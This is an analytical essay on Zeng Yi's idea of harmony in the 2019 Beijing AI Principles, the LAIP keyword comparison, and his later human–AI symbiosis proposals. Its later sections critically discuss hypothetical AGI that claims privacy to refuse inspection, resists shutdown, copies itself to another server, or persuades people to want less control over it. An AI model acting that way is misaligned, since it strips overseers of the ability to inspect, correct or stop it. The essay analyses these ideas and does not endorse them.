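# Harmony in the 2019 Beijing AI Principles: what Zeng Yi and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence meant by it

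## Zeng Yi's first proposals and the Linking AI Principles project, to 2018

The Beijing AI Principles are fifteen short statements on how people should research, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released them on 25 May 2019. One of the fifteen is titled "Harmony and Cooperation". The Chinese word for harmony, *hexie* (和谐), has long been used in Confucian philosophy and, more recently and more awkwardly, in Chinese politics. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter, according to *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). He had already led a proposal on harmony between humans and AI in 2018.

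Zeng is a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation, where he works on AI modelled on the brain. The Berggruen Institute's biographical page, *Yi Zeng*, also lists a seat on the science ministry's national committee for AI governance and a fellowship at Berggruen's China centre from 2018 to 2020. By April 2025, he was also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (*Yi Zeng*, 2025).

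Zeng was interested in AI ethics before BAAI existed. BAAI opened on 14 November 2018, with the science minister and the mayor of Beijing attending. Deng (2018) reports in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* that the Beijing city and Haidian district governments direct and support it. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its backers, along with companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The state supplies funding and government data.

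Zeng directed BAAI's research centre on AI ethics, which the Berggruen Institute calls the Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance and DigiChina calls the Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety. Xinhua called him "BAAI director" in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), probably shortening his title. The head of the academy was its dean, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist from Peking University. Zeng could therefore speak with authority about harmony for the centre that issued the principles, but not for the whole academy.

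### Two histories of *hexie*

The older sense goes back to the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) translates a line from passage 13.23 as "the exemplary person pursues harmony (*ho*), not sameness". Chinese speakers know this idea as *he er bu tong* (和而不同), harmony without sameness. Classical commentators illustrated it with *keng*, a millet gruel to which cooks added whatever the place and season offered. The dish depends on its ingredients being different.

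In *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006), the philosopher Chenyang Li calls harmony "probably the most cherished ideal in Chinese culture" and arguably the most understudied. In *New Book by Chenyang Li*, an online discussion of a later work, he describes Confucian harmony as a state that includes creative tension, and points to the Confucian duty of ministers to remonstrate with rulers and of sons with fathers. He also says that he gives strife a larger role than most Confucian scholars do, so his reading may not be the usual one within the tradition.

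The political sense of "harmony" comes from Hu Jintao, who led China in the 2000s. The China Media Project traces the leadership's talk of a "harmonious society" to 2004, while China Digital Times dates the doctrine to 2006 and describes it as a shift in focus from economic growth to income inequality and other threats to social stability. Online censorship continued throughout, and when a censor deleted a post, Chinese internet users said that it had been "harmonised" (*bei hexie*, 被和谐). This led to a pun on "river crab" (河蟹), which sounds nearly the same as *hexie*, and in older slang a crab is a bully, as China Digital Times' *River crab* explains. The later charge that harmony in AI ethics means conformity draws on this political history.

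In slides for a November 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) traced the root of harmony to Confucius and extended it from the self, the family and governments to different races and countries, and then to humans and AI. One slide includes the line "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which is close to a translation of *he er bu tong*. His 2018 proposals are less explicit about their origins.

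### The Harmonious AI Principles

The earliest of these proposals is the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (HAIP), which appeared in 2018. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), which Zeng wrote with two colleagues at the end of that year, cites HAIP as a web page on the servers of Zeng's institute but does not quote it. The accounts of HAIP's contents are less direct. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Gal, 2019) is a chapter that surveys attitudes to AI and robots in China, Japan and South Korea. Heath (2020) summarised it under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and the duties described here come from that summary. Because the summary is two steps removed from Zeng's text, it is good evidence for HAIP's general direction but poor evidence for its exact terms.

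HAIP seeks harmony between humans on one side and AI and robots on the other, through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. Most AI principles of the time placed duties on developers, or on the systems themselves, for the benefit of people, but HAIP also gives people duties toward AI. Heath mentions two examples, that AI should have privacy and that humans should not show bias against machines. The summary lists no separate duties for AI beyond the respect, empathy and altruism that each side owes the other.

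Privacy ordinarily protects someone who has an interest in keeping things to themselves, and bias ordinarily wrongs someone who can be treated unfairly. Both examples therefore presuppose that a machine is, or will become, that kind of someone. A right to privacy for AI could also make it harder for engineers and regulators to look inside a system and find out why it behaved as it did. Zeng may have limited the right to certain kinds of future systems, or ranked it below safety, but the summary includes neither qualification.

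HAIP also differed from official thinking in China. Gal found that Chinese policy was moving towards guidelines that treat AI as a tool, while scholars and popular culture explored the idea of AI as a partner. Like HAIP, a proposal from Hanniman Huang belongs to this second camp. It would treat AI and robots as a new species and eventually as part of human society. The two proposals are separate, though accounts tend to conflate them. "Harmony" also had other uses in Chinese discussions of technology. A national textbook on engineering ethics, which Heath quotes, lists as Chinese characteristics that "the group precedes the individual, and harmony precedes conflict". The textbook is ranking values among people, whereas harmony in HAIP, as far as the summary shows, is a relation between people and machines. The summary does not mention ranking the group above the individual.

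### How Linking AI Principles compares documents

By 2018 companies, governments and campaign groups were publishing AI principles, and Zeng's second project that year was a way to compare them. Linking AI Principles (LAIP) is both a website and the December 2018 paper mentioned earlier. The paper's title page lists affiliations with the Institute of Automation, the academy's university and the Berggruen Institute's China centre. It does not list BAAI, which was then a few weeks old. A science ministry project on the social ethics of AI funded the work.

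Zeng and colleagues gathered 27 proposals. They took only documents about the general governance of AI, usually written item by item, and left out technical standards and the older principles for robots. From each they extracted the words that carried the point, in most cases the titles of the principles, plus enough of the commentary to make the extract intelligible. They then sorted the proposals by origin:

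- thirteen from academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations, HAIP among them;
- four from governments;
- ten from industry, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI.

The comparison uses ten topics: humanity, collaboration, share, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI/ASI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which would match humans in all cognitive abilities, and ASI is artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them. The team chose keywords for each topic by hand. For instance, "dialogue" and "partnership" count towards collaboration, "equity" towards share, and "bias" and "justice" towards fairness.

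Two documents can make the same point in different words, so the team expanded the lists with word2vec, which represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The team used vectors that Google had trained on news text and measured the closeness of two words *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, (*u*·*v*)/(|*u*||*v*|). The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the words are unrelated.

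This gives a ranked list of candidates for each keyword, closest first. The team went down each list to the first word whose meaning had obviously strayed from the keyword's, and discarded everything with a lower score. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". The team also added some phrases of similar meaning.

Topic coverage, the main measure, is the number of topics that a proposal mentions at least once, divided by ten. A proposal that uses the word "privacy" once gets the same credit for that topic as one with a chapter on it. A second ranking gives more credit to proposals that use a wider range of keywords.

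### What the counts showed

One proposal touched all ten topics. Eight of the ten highest-ranking proposals on keywords were also in the top ten on topic coverage, so the two measures mostly agree. The software company SAP came tenth on keywords but only joint fourteenth on topics, because its principles focus on collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety and may omit the topics of share, accountability and AGI/ASI. HAIP, one of Zeng's own proposals, covered eight of the ten topics, which put it joint seventh, but it came sixteenth on keywords. Zeng and colleagues candidly explain that it covers the topics "without going through much of the details", which suggests that HAIP was a short statement of outlook.

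The three groups of publishers also differed. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about security and privacy. Governments wrote more about security, and significantly less than academia about accountability. The authors guess that companies stand to gain from collaboration and find privacy and security sensitive subjects.

The evidence for these group differences is weak. There were only four government documents, and two came from the same Japanese ministry. The "academia" group includes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies that could as easily be classed as industry. Ten topics across three groups also allow thirty pairwise comparisons, and at the paper's threshold of *p* < 0.05, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences. The paper mentions no correction for this. Government documents may tend to omit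 accountability, but four are too few to show it.

HAIP is the only Chinese proposal among the 27 in the sample. Four came from Japan, and the others from North America, Europe or international bodies. The 2018 paper therefore provides very little evidence about common ground between China and the rest of the world.

### Words and meanings

"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" acknowledges that documents can use the same word to mean different things. Its best example is "race". In the Asilomar AI Principles, a list published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, the word refers to an arms race and so belongs with collaboration. In the principles of UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, it appears beside gender and sexual orientation and belongs with fairness. Similarly, the Asilomar principles treat "self-improvement" as a hazard in advanced AI, while the Japanese Society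 for Artificial Intelligence asks it of researchers. Neither word is among the hand-picked keywords, so these examples don't show that differences in meaning distorted a score. "Transparency", however, is a keyword. Some documents call for it so that people can check whether a decision is fair, and others so that engineers can keep a system under control, but the method counts both uses the same way.

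HAIP itself is a sharper test than any of these. If its text used the words in Heath's summary, a demand that AI should have privacy would score under "privacy", just as a demand to protect citizens' data would. A rule against human bias towards machines would score under "fairness", along with rules against algorithms that discriminate by sex or skin colour. The scoring would then count features that distinguish HAIP from other proposals as similarities. HAIP scored on eight of the ten topics, and some of those matches may be of this kind.

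Neither "harmony" nor "symbiosis", the word Zeng would soon attach to it, is a keyword, but "human-centered" and "human-friendly" are listed under humanity. The keywords could therefore be used to identify a document's references to placing humans at the centre, but not its proposal for a harmony of humans and AI.

The status of AI has no topic either, although the paper discusses it. Zeng and his co-authors note that the engineers' association IEEE wanted AI to remain subordinate to human judgement and control, without rights equal to human rights. IBM did not expect its systems to become conscious at all. The Japanese society wrote that an AI must follow the same guidelines as the society's members if it is to become a member, or something like a member, of society. The Montreal Declaration extended its concern to every creature able to feel. HAIP contributed to this disagreement, which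 the numbers do not reflect at all.

LAIP is a good index, and a reader can use it to find out quickly which documents mention superintelligence. It works poorly as a measure of what the documents value. Widening the keyword lists turned up many more topics, which Zeng and colleagues took as a gain in accuracy, but they do not report comparing the results with a human reading of the same texts.

### A growing database, and a claim of convergence

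A project page of April 2019, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), let readers compare proposals by keyword, topic and paragraph. Its stated aim was to understand how far the proposals share values, differ and complete each other. By the end of October 2020 Zeng counted at least 76 proposals, nearly three times the original number. He also reported that none covered more than 70 per cent of a set of "finer topics", whereas in 2018 one proposal had covered every topic. Coverage fell because the topics were divided more finely, not because the principles had become narrower, and any such figure depends heavily on who chooses the topics.

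Zeng's team chose the keywords for the 2018 paper, among them privacy, safety and fairness, before counting anything, so the keywords are not a finding. Other writers have nonetheless read the project as evidence of agreement. *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, a Chinese survey of AI ethics and governance technology, describes what appears to be the same study as one in which BAAI researchers collected more than twenty proposals and identified the keywords they had in common.

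Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes much further in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025). He argues that ethical values arise in the encounter between cultures, so nobody needs to choose between imposing one universal code and leaving each culture to its own. His empirical evidence comes from LAIP, which he consulted in May 2024 and describes as holding over 100 frameworks. He finds "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity" on ten dimensions, including fairness, transparency, sustainability and human dignity.

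Younas's evidence is his "own interpretive reading of the project's keyword taxonomy". He gives no counts, no sample of documents and no comparison between regions. Six of his ten dimensions are topics from the 2018 scheme under the same names, and well-being and dignity are keywords within it. Finding these values in the scheme therefore shows what Zeng's team thought worth looking for. Younas also allows that fairness may mean equity in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third, and thinks it is enough that all of them recognise fairness as a question worth addressing together. That is a reasonable hope, but it is much weaker than deep convergence, and it repeats the problem of "race" on a larger scale.

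His observation that many frameworks cite or echo one another is more convincing. This would produce a common vocabulary, and it might be the beginning of the exchange he has in mind, or it might be copying. Telling the two apart would require reading what each document requires, of whom and for whose benefit, which the keyword scheme does not show.

### From "human-centered" to "harmonious"

Zeng instead concluded from the comparison that no single set of principles is complete and that the sets should complement one another within a larger framework. In the 2020 slides he wrote that proposals should not compete, since together they make up the global picture. This loosely resembles the classical commentators' gruel, in which the cook works with the differences between ingredients, though the 2018 paper does not draw that analogy.

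"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" closes with three recommendations. The first is that academia and industry should strengthen their work on safety, which Zeng and his colleagues thought many companies had not taken seriously. The second is that the writers of principles should plan for AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 proposals left out. The paper's method supports this second recommendation rather well, because "superintelligence" has few synonyms and even fewer double meanings. The third is headed "From Human-centered to Harmonious Principle Design". Zeng and his colleagues write that existing proposals concentrate on benefits to humans and neglect the fact that human society is itself changing. They ask for a design "considering both human and future AI as cognitive living systems".

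The paper's counts have no bearing on this last step, and given the keywords counted, they could not. The step comes from the outlook that Zeng had already set out in HAIP. It needs its own argument, but the paper does not explain why anyone should expect AI to become a living system, or what humans would owe it if it did. Nor does the paper define "harmonious" or mention Confucius. It does specify that the harmony is between human beings and future AI, which excludes the relations between citizens and their government that Hu's slogan was about.

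The idea of AI as something alive persisted in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), a document from Zeng's circle. The missing definition of harmony had appeared earlier, in an essay by Danit Gal for the innovation foundation Nesta. Gal reports Zeng's explanation that "optimising symbiosis", a phrase in the Beijing AI Principles, refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together without competing.

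## The "Harmony and Cooperation" principle of May 2019 and how it was explained

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, less than six months after Zeng and his colleagues had called for a move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the industry alliance AITISA endorsed them the same day. Xinhua reported that an industry alliance including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent took part. TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, lists the three companies as separate endorsers, but *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* names the alliance but no individual companies. TechNode also dates the release to 28 May, two days after Xinhua had reported it.

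"Beijing" in the title means the city and its institutions. The principles had state support but were not state policy. TechNode pointed out that the State Council, China's cabinet, neither wrote nor endorsed the document, though TechNode guessed that the science ministry had "very likely" approved it. Gal's essay for Nesta also describes the ministry as a backer, and says that many stakeholders were consulted in the drafting.

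### The twelfth of fifteen

The drafters arranged the principles by stage:

- **Research and development (seven):** Do Good; For Humanity; Be Responsible; Control Risks; Be Ethical; Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share.
- **Use (three):** Use Wisely and Properly; Informed-consent; Education and Training.
- **Governance (five):** Optimizing Employment; Harmony and Cooperation; Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation; Long-term Planning.

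"Harmony and Cooperation" is a single sentence. Its first half calls for cooperation to build an AI governance "ecosystem" that is interdisciplinary, cross-domain, cross-sectoral, cross-organizational, cross-regional, global and comprehensive. Most of these adjectives refer to a boundary between fields, industries, organisations or parts of the world, and the bodies on either side are the ones that should cooperate.

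The first of the principle's three purposes is to avoid a "malicious AI race". The drafters did not define "malicious". It could mean that rivals cut corners on safety to get ahead, which shared safety standards might help prevent, or that they want AI in order to harm each other, which is closer to an arms control problem. The word also seems to leave room for ordinary competition, which fits the aim in "Open and Share" of preventing data and platform monopolies.

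The second purpose, sharing experience of governance, is more modest, since two countries can tell each other how they regulate face recognition and still regulate it differently. The third is to cope jointly with the impact of AI "with the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'". In biology, symbiosis means that different species live in close association, including when one is a parasite on the other. Optimising it presumably means arranging the association so that everyone in it benefits. The clause does not identify the members of this symbiosis, and it mentions AI only as something whose effects the cooperating parties must handle. This differs greatly from HAIP, in which humans had duties towards machines.

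The word "harmony" appears only in the clause's title, so deleting it would leave every request in the clause unchanged. The clause contains no rules about what citizens may think or say, and no request that a government secure agreement among them.

The Chinese version does not seem to change this reading. The blogger greentfrapp, in *Beijing's AI Principles*, worked from the Chinese soon after the release and found no significant difference from the English apart from some mistranslations. These notes explain the harmony clause as cooperation between different fields and organisations, but they are informal and omit one of the seven research principles, so they are weak evidence about small differences in wording. The Chinese title does differ from the English. It is *Rengong zhineng Beijing gongshi* (人工智能北京共识), a Beijing "consensus" on AI, which emphasises agreement among the document's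 backers more than "principles" does.

### The clauses around it

Other parts of the document deal with individuals more directly. "For Humanity" asks developers to respect people's privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights "sufficiently", but does not define what is sufficient. It also asks that AI conform to "the overall interests of mankind", which an official could cite against a person who objects to a system. "Informed-consent" is more practical, because it asks for ways to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens. "Be Diverse and Inclusive" concerns who benefits from AI, especially people its makers easily overlook, and does not mention diversity of opinion. Freedom and autonomy, in their ordinary sense, cover dissent, but the drafters did not mention it separately.

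The preamble supports "a community of common destiny", an official Chinese phrase (*renlei mingyun gongtongti*, 人类命运共同体) that official translators also render as "a human community with a shared future". The phrase also appears in the national governance principles of June 2019 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The government uses it mainly for relations between countries. In the Beijing text, it matches the international scope of the harmony clause and shows that the drafters were comfortable with the state's vocabulary.

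The keyword method of 2018 would capture very little of this. The following count is illustrative and does not come from Zeng's team. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, "cooperation" is a keyword for the topic of collaboration, and "share" is one for the topic of the same name. The harmony clause contains both words but no hand-picked keyword for the other eight topics, so its topic coverage is 2/10. The second match is doubtful, because the other keywords under "share" include "equity" and "inequality", which concern who gets what, while the clause is about exchanging experience. Changing the title to "Efficiency and Cooperation" and deleting "Optimizing Symbiosis" would not change the score.

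### Zeng's explanations

The text is BAAI's statement as an institution, and it contains no definition of harmony. Zeng gave the explanations, speaking in several different roles.

At the release, Zeng spoke for the people behind the document, telling Xinhua that "we" expected organisations, institutions and countries to cooperate in depth "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". This is the nearest thing to an institutional explanation, and it fits the clause closely. It also makes cooperation the means and harmony the result, whereas the principle's title only joins the two with "and". Zeng described the principles as a statement of position and an invitation to dialogue with other countries, which may be why an English version appeared at once.

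Three weeks later Zeng spoke as a member of the national committee on AI governance, at the launch of the committee's own principles. He said that many companies were developing "human-centric approaches", whereas "China's point of view" was that AI should promote harmony between people and ecology. Liu (2019) reported the remark in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, for the state broadcaster CGTN. The reported remark does not mention cooperation between institutions. The Beijing text gives some support to this wider sense of harmony, which includes nature, because its preamble and first principle call for AI that benefits nature as well as people. It gives less support to the contrast with human-centred AI, because it is fairly human-centred itself. Its second principle is that AI research should serve humanity and conform to human values.

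Zeng's next recorded remark on harmony is brief. At the Beijing Forum, an annual academic conference, on 3 November 2019, he spoke mainly about giving a robot a "self-model" as a way to instil human values in it. Peking University's *[Beijing Forum 2019] Taking control of the wheel in artificial intelligence* (2019) adds only that he touched on Chinese perspectives, "from the principle of harmony (和)" to that year's AI governance principles. The *Analects* uses the single character 和, while Hu's slogan used the compound 和谐. The single character here could reflect Zeng's choice of source or just the reporter's shorthand.

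The fullest explanation is in Zeng's slides of November 2020, eighteen months after the release. There he equates harmony with optimizing symbiosis, in the phrase "Harmony (optimizing symbiosis)". He extends Confucian harmony outwards from the self and the family, in a sequence that resembles that of the *Great Learning*, a Confucian classic that moves from cultivating oneself to ordering the family, governing the state and bringing peace to the world. His first step includes "governments" alongside self and family, which brings in the relation between a person and the authorities. The 2019 clause had left that relation out, and Zeng does not say on the slide what harmony would require of either side.

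On the slides, above the reference to Confucius, Zeng placed *he zhong gong ji* (和衷共济), an idiom about people working with one heart to cross the water together, beside an image of everyone on Noah's ark. The idiom stresses common purpose, whereas his line "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" stresses variety. A later slide on governance among many cultures proposes looking for common views, extending them, reducing differences and controlling differences, with "Optimizing Symbiosis" as the goal. "Control differences" probably translates *guankong fenqi* (管控分歧), a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy for keeping disagreements between states from escalating, though it sounds alarming in English. "Reduce differences" is harder to reconcile with harmony without sameness, unless Zeng meant only those differences that prevent countries from cooperating.

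The slides also make it harder to read the whole philosophy back into the 2019 text. On a chart of schools of thought about AI, Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, put them under "AI for Sustainable Development", together with the national committee. He listed "Harmonious AI" and "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" as a separate entry, so he did not treat the Beijing principles as the main example of harmonious AI.

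### The national principles of June 2019

The document that Zeng was helping to launch in June was the national governance principles, issued on 17 June 2019. An expert committee under the science ministry wrote them as its main task for the year, after collecting suggestions online and consulting experts. Xue Lan directed the committee. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* lists the result as a central government document. It differs from the Beijing text on almost every point that matters for harmony:

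| | Beijing AI Principles | National governance principles |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 May 2019 | 17 June 2019 |
| Issued by | BAAI | Expert committee under the science ministry |
| Number of principles | Fifteen | Eight |
| Place of harmony | Twelfth, with cooperation | First, with friendliness |
| Who is in harmony | Institutions and countries, by Zeng's account at the release | Humans and machines |
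| Conditions in the same clause | None | Societal security; people's rights and interests |

Under the first national principle in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the objective of AI is the common well-being of humanity, and developers should "promote human-machine harmony". They must proceed on "the premise of safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights". International cooperation, the whole substance of the Beijing clause, is a separate seventh principle, "Open collaboration". Ecology appears in the preamble and in the third principle's call for green development. So although Zeng made his remark about humans and ecology at the national launch, it fits the Beijing text better than the harmony clause his committee had just published.

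Translation matters more here than for the Beijing clause. The official English version, posted by the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), has "social security", which an English reader may take to mean pensions and unemployment benefit. The Chinese text of the national principles uses *shehui anquan* (社会安全), the safety or security of society, which a government can easily interpret to include public order. Both English versions also have "human rights", but the Chinese is *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), people's rights and interests, which is looser than the standard term for human rights, *renquan* (人权). A critic who suspects that harmony means keeping order can find more support in this clause than in the Beijing one, which does not contain "societal security".

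The national clause also scores 2/10 on the hand-picked keywords of 2018, matching the topics of humanity and security. The two clauses on harmony would thus share no topic. The security match is another coincidence of wording, because the other keywords in that topic, such as "cyberattack" and "hacks", concern computers.

The two documents are easy to confuse because they came out 23 days apart, both involve Zeng and both mention harmony. You On AI Field Guide's *The Beijing AI Principles* gives BAAI as the source and 25 May as the date, but lists the eight national principles as the contents. It then argues that Zeng's document puts harmony first and individual rights second, and that this order is the document's central philosophical claim. The argument cannot apply to the Beijing text, in which respect for freedom and rights comes second and harmony twelfth. It is uncertain even for the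 national text, since the committee did not say that earlier principles outrank later ones. Zeng's slides list the two documents separately, each with its date.

The state also did not keep harmony as its leading term. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 repeats the national clause's wording on common well-being, societal security and people's rights and interests almost exactly, but introduces it with *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), putting people first. This is close to the human-centred approach that Zeng had contrasted with "China's point of view" four years earlier.

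### Too general to apply?

The first complaint in English about the Beijing text was that AI principles in general were too vague, and it had little to do with Confucius. In June 2019 TechNode asked for concrete examples in place of "fluffy, feel-good utterances we can all agree on", and quoted an Oxford researcher who thought the world had enough AI principles already. TechNode found more substance in the Beijing text than in the principles published three days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because the Beijing drafters separated research, use and governance and acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence. greentfrapp suspected from the general language that the drafters had not put in much effort. Gal's account of a broad consultation counts against that suspicion, and she calls the document's approach to ethics "applied".

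The complaint applies more to the harmony clause than to most of the others. A user can check whether a company offers a way to withdraw data, as the "Informed-consent" clause suggests. The harmony clause calls for cooperation but assigns no one to bring it about and proposes no forum or first step. Two laboratories racing each other could both accept the clause, and each could claim that only the other was racing maliciously.

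The fourteenth principle, "Subdivision and Implementation", calls for "more specific and detailed guidelines" for particular fields and uses of AI, and the thirteenth calls for revisions as the technology develops. On this reading, the fifteen principles were a starting point. BAAI later added principles on AI for children, which a timeline by MERICS (2021), a Berlin think tank that studies China, dates to September 2020. *Artificial Intelligence for Children* starts from the particular vulnerability of children, and Zeng's slides show nineteen items in it, including privacy protection, explanations suited to the audience and the child's "expression of will". These are still principles, but they would give the designer of a classroom app more guidance than the 2019 text.

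MERICS nevertheless found a large gap in China between broad principles of AI ethics and the standards, laws and company rules that would put them into practice. The gap is probably hardest to close for "Harmony and Cooperation". A detailed guideline on avoiding a malicious race would have to specify what rival companies and governments should do when one of them is ahead, and BAAI, a research academy, had no authority to bind them.

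## From harmony to a society shared with AI, 2020 to 2026

In the 2019 Beijing clause, harmony meant cooperation between institutions and countries. Zeng extended it to the relationship between humans and AI in his November 2020 slides, and his main writings on harmony since then have been about that relationship.

### Tool, partner or enemy

In a 2020 slide, Zeng sorted the possible relations between humans and AI into tools, partners, and "Competitors/Enemies", and wrote "Most Countries in Western Society" beside the last category. He kept the diagram and the label in a later set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*. In an interview for CGTN's *What Lies Ahead As We Embrace AI?* (2024), he also called the partner a "quasi-member" of society, a term the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had used in 2017. He said AI will remain a tool in the short term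 and could become a quasi-member in the long run.

Little evidence supports the claim about the West. Zeng cites no survey of Western opinion of AI on either set of slides. Another slide from 2020 lists visions of AI that he attributes mostly to Western organisations, including "responsible" AI at Google, "trustworthy" AI from the European Union's expert group and "human-centered" AI at Stanford. These programmes aim to make a useful tool work as it should. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also on the list, does fear that AI could destroy humanity, but Zeng shared that fear by 2026.

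He does not treat any of the roles as inevitable. According to Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, he told the Peking University college in November 2025 that the outcome depends above all on how people choose to build AI today.

### The symbiosis principles of 2023

Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun set out terms for the partnership in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, written for the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng directs. BAAI's name appeared under Zeng's on the 2020 slides, but he did not list a post there in 2023, so the document is evidence of his views, not the academy's.

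The drafters place five forms of intelligent life at the "human-based" core of a sustainable symbiotic society: ordinary humans, humans with intelligence augmented by extensions such as brain-computer interfaces, digital humans, AGI and superintelligence. Digital humans would be copies of people made by simulating or uploading their minds. Around this core they add non-human animals, plants, artificial animals and artificial plants, which makes nine forms of life, and they leave room for more.

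Today's AI is not a member of this society, because the drafters regard it as machine intelligence, a lifeless tool, whereas AGI and superintelligence "have life" by definition. They offer no test for telling the two apart, and Zeng does not accept behaviour as proof. His later slides question Turing's idea that a machine that behaves as intelligently as a human is as intelligent as one. A system could therefore match people at every task and still have no claim to membership. In People's Daily's January interview on superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), Zeng described AGI, as the term is now used, as an information-processing tool and compared only superintelligence to life. AGI in that sense would not be a member of the society either.

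The duties come in three lists:

- AGI and superintelligence have eleven: nature-inspired humanization, artificial consciousness, artificial emotion, empathy and altruism, safety, respect for privacy, avoiding bias against and misunderstanding of humans, enabling human transformation, common morality and ethics, constraint mechanisms, and existence protection.
- Humans have six: respect for life, empathy, respect for AI's privacy, avoiding bias and discrimination, creators' responsibility, and legal adaptation.
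- Both share five: to respect each other's values, rights and freedom to choose; to respect "diversity of intelligence", meaning its different levels and forms; to cooperate and reconcile their interests; to build trust; and to promote a lasting symbiosis.

HAIP, the 2018 forerunner, already included privacy for AI and a ban on human bias against machines. Here, both protections apply only to advanced AI, and the AI's privacy is subordinate to human safety.

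The drafters expect a superintelligence to exceed people in empathy and altruism, because it would exceed them in every cognitive function, including social intelligence. A superintelligence would by definition be better at reading other minds, because that is an ability. But altruism is a motive, and reading people well does not make someone altruistic, as confidence tricksters show. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) defines an empathetic agent as one that models the mental states of others, and notes that it could use this knowledge "for cooperative or competitive purposes". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the more general objection that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

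The drafters seem partly aware of the problem, since they also tell designers to build in empathy, which would be unnecessary if empathy came with intelligence. By 2026 Zeng was less confident. He said in the same interview that people hope superintelligence will be "superaltruistic", "but what if it turns out to be 'super-malevolent'?" China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts the interview in English.

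### An AI that refuses inspection

Suppose that a regulator wants to examine the inner workings of an AGI, and the AGI objects that its memories are private. Humans must respect its privacy provided that it poses no "actual challenge to human safety". But the regulator wants to inspect the AGI to find out whether it poses one. If "actual" means demonstrated, she needs the results of the inspection before she may begin it. The drafters could have used wider wording, as they did in their safety clause for AI, which covers "known and potential" problems.

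When the AGI's privacy affects people, it must explain itself to gain their trust. But its explanation is of little use to the regulator if she doubts its honesty. The clause on creators' responsibility helps her more, since it tells humans to check and verify the intelligent beings they help build, though it is less clear that the clause covers an official who did not help build them. A law on access would probably settle the matter, because AI must comply with human laws, but the drafters also want AGI and superintelligence to take part in writing the laws of the new society.

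Suppose the regulator wants to shut the system down. AGI and superintelligence "need to protect their existence" as long as they endanger no one, unless they break the law and a legal decision ends their lives. This exception covers a guilty AGI, but not one that has broken no law and that the regulator merely suspects, or one that its maker wants to replace with a safer model. The human duty to respect life protects AGI and superintelligence as groups, except where they pose an extreme existential risk, so it offers little guidance on switching off a single system.

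The drafters also do not say whether a pause counts as death if engineers keep a full copy. They do not rule out an AGI protecting itself by copying itself to another server, which most engineers would call a loss of control even if it injured no one directly. They want conflicts of interest reconciled "based on empathy and altruism", but do not say which clauses take priority or who decides.

### Why human values would have to change

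Value alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people want and approve of. In later slides, Zeng calls this insufficient, and Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain why in more detail in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. They see "no reasonable logic" for expecting AGI and superintelligence to keep conventional human values, since such systems would have the ability and the will to improve on a human-centred value system. They expect these systems to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. AI also learns from the record of how people treat nature and each other, including their selfishness. In the slides, Zeng says that aligning humans with the future is harder than aligning AI with humans, because human minds change slowly.

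The argument from ability and will is the weaker one. An AI that can revise its values would presumably judge any change by the values it already has, so if it cared about people, it would have a reason to refuse a change that made it care less. If it dropped human values anyway, that might be a design failure and no reason for people to follow it.

The argument from human faults is better. An AI fixed to the prevailing values of 1800 would have defended slavery. But people abandoned those values after arguing among themselves, which is different from adjusting to the wishes of a more powerful party. If both humans and AI may change their values, a disagreement between them no longer shows which is at fault. An AI that persuaded people to want less control over it could pass as co-aligned.

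Zeng and colleagues partly guard against this, because in their vision humans keep the ultimate decision and the superintelligence "remains fundamentally human-centric". That is in tension with their prediction that it will outgrow human-centred values. Perhaps they mean that it would keep human welfare at the centre and discard human prejudice, but somebody would still have to decide which values are prejudices.

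### Super Co-alignment

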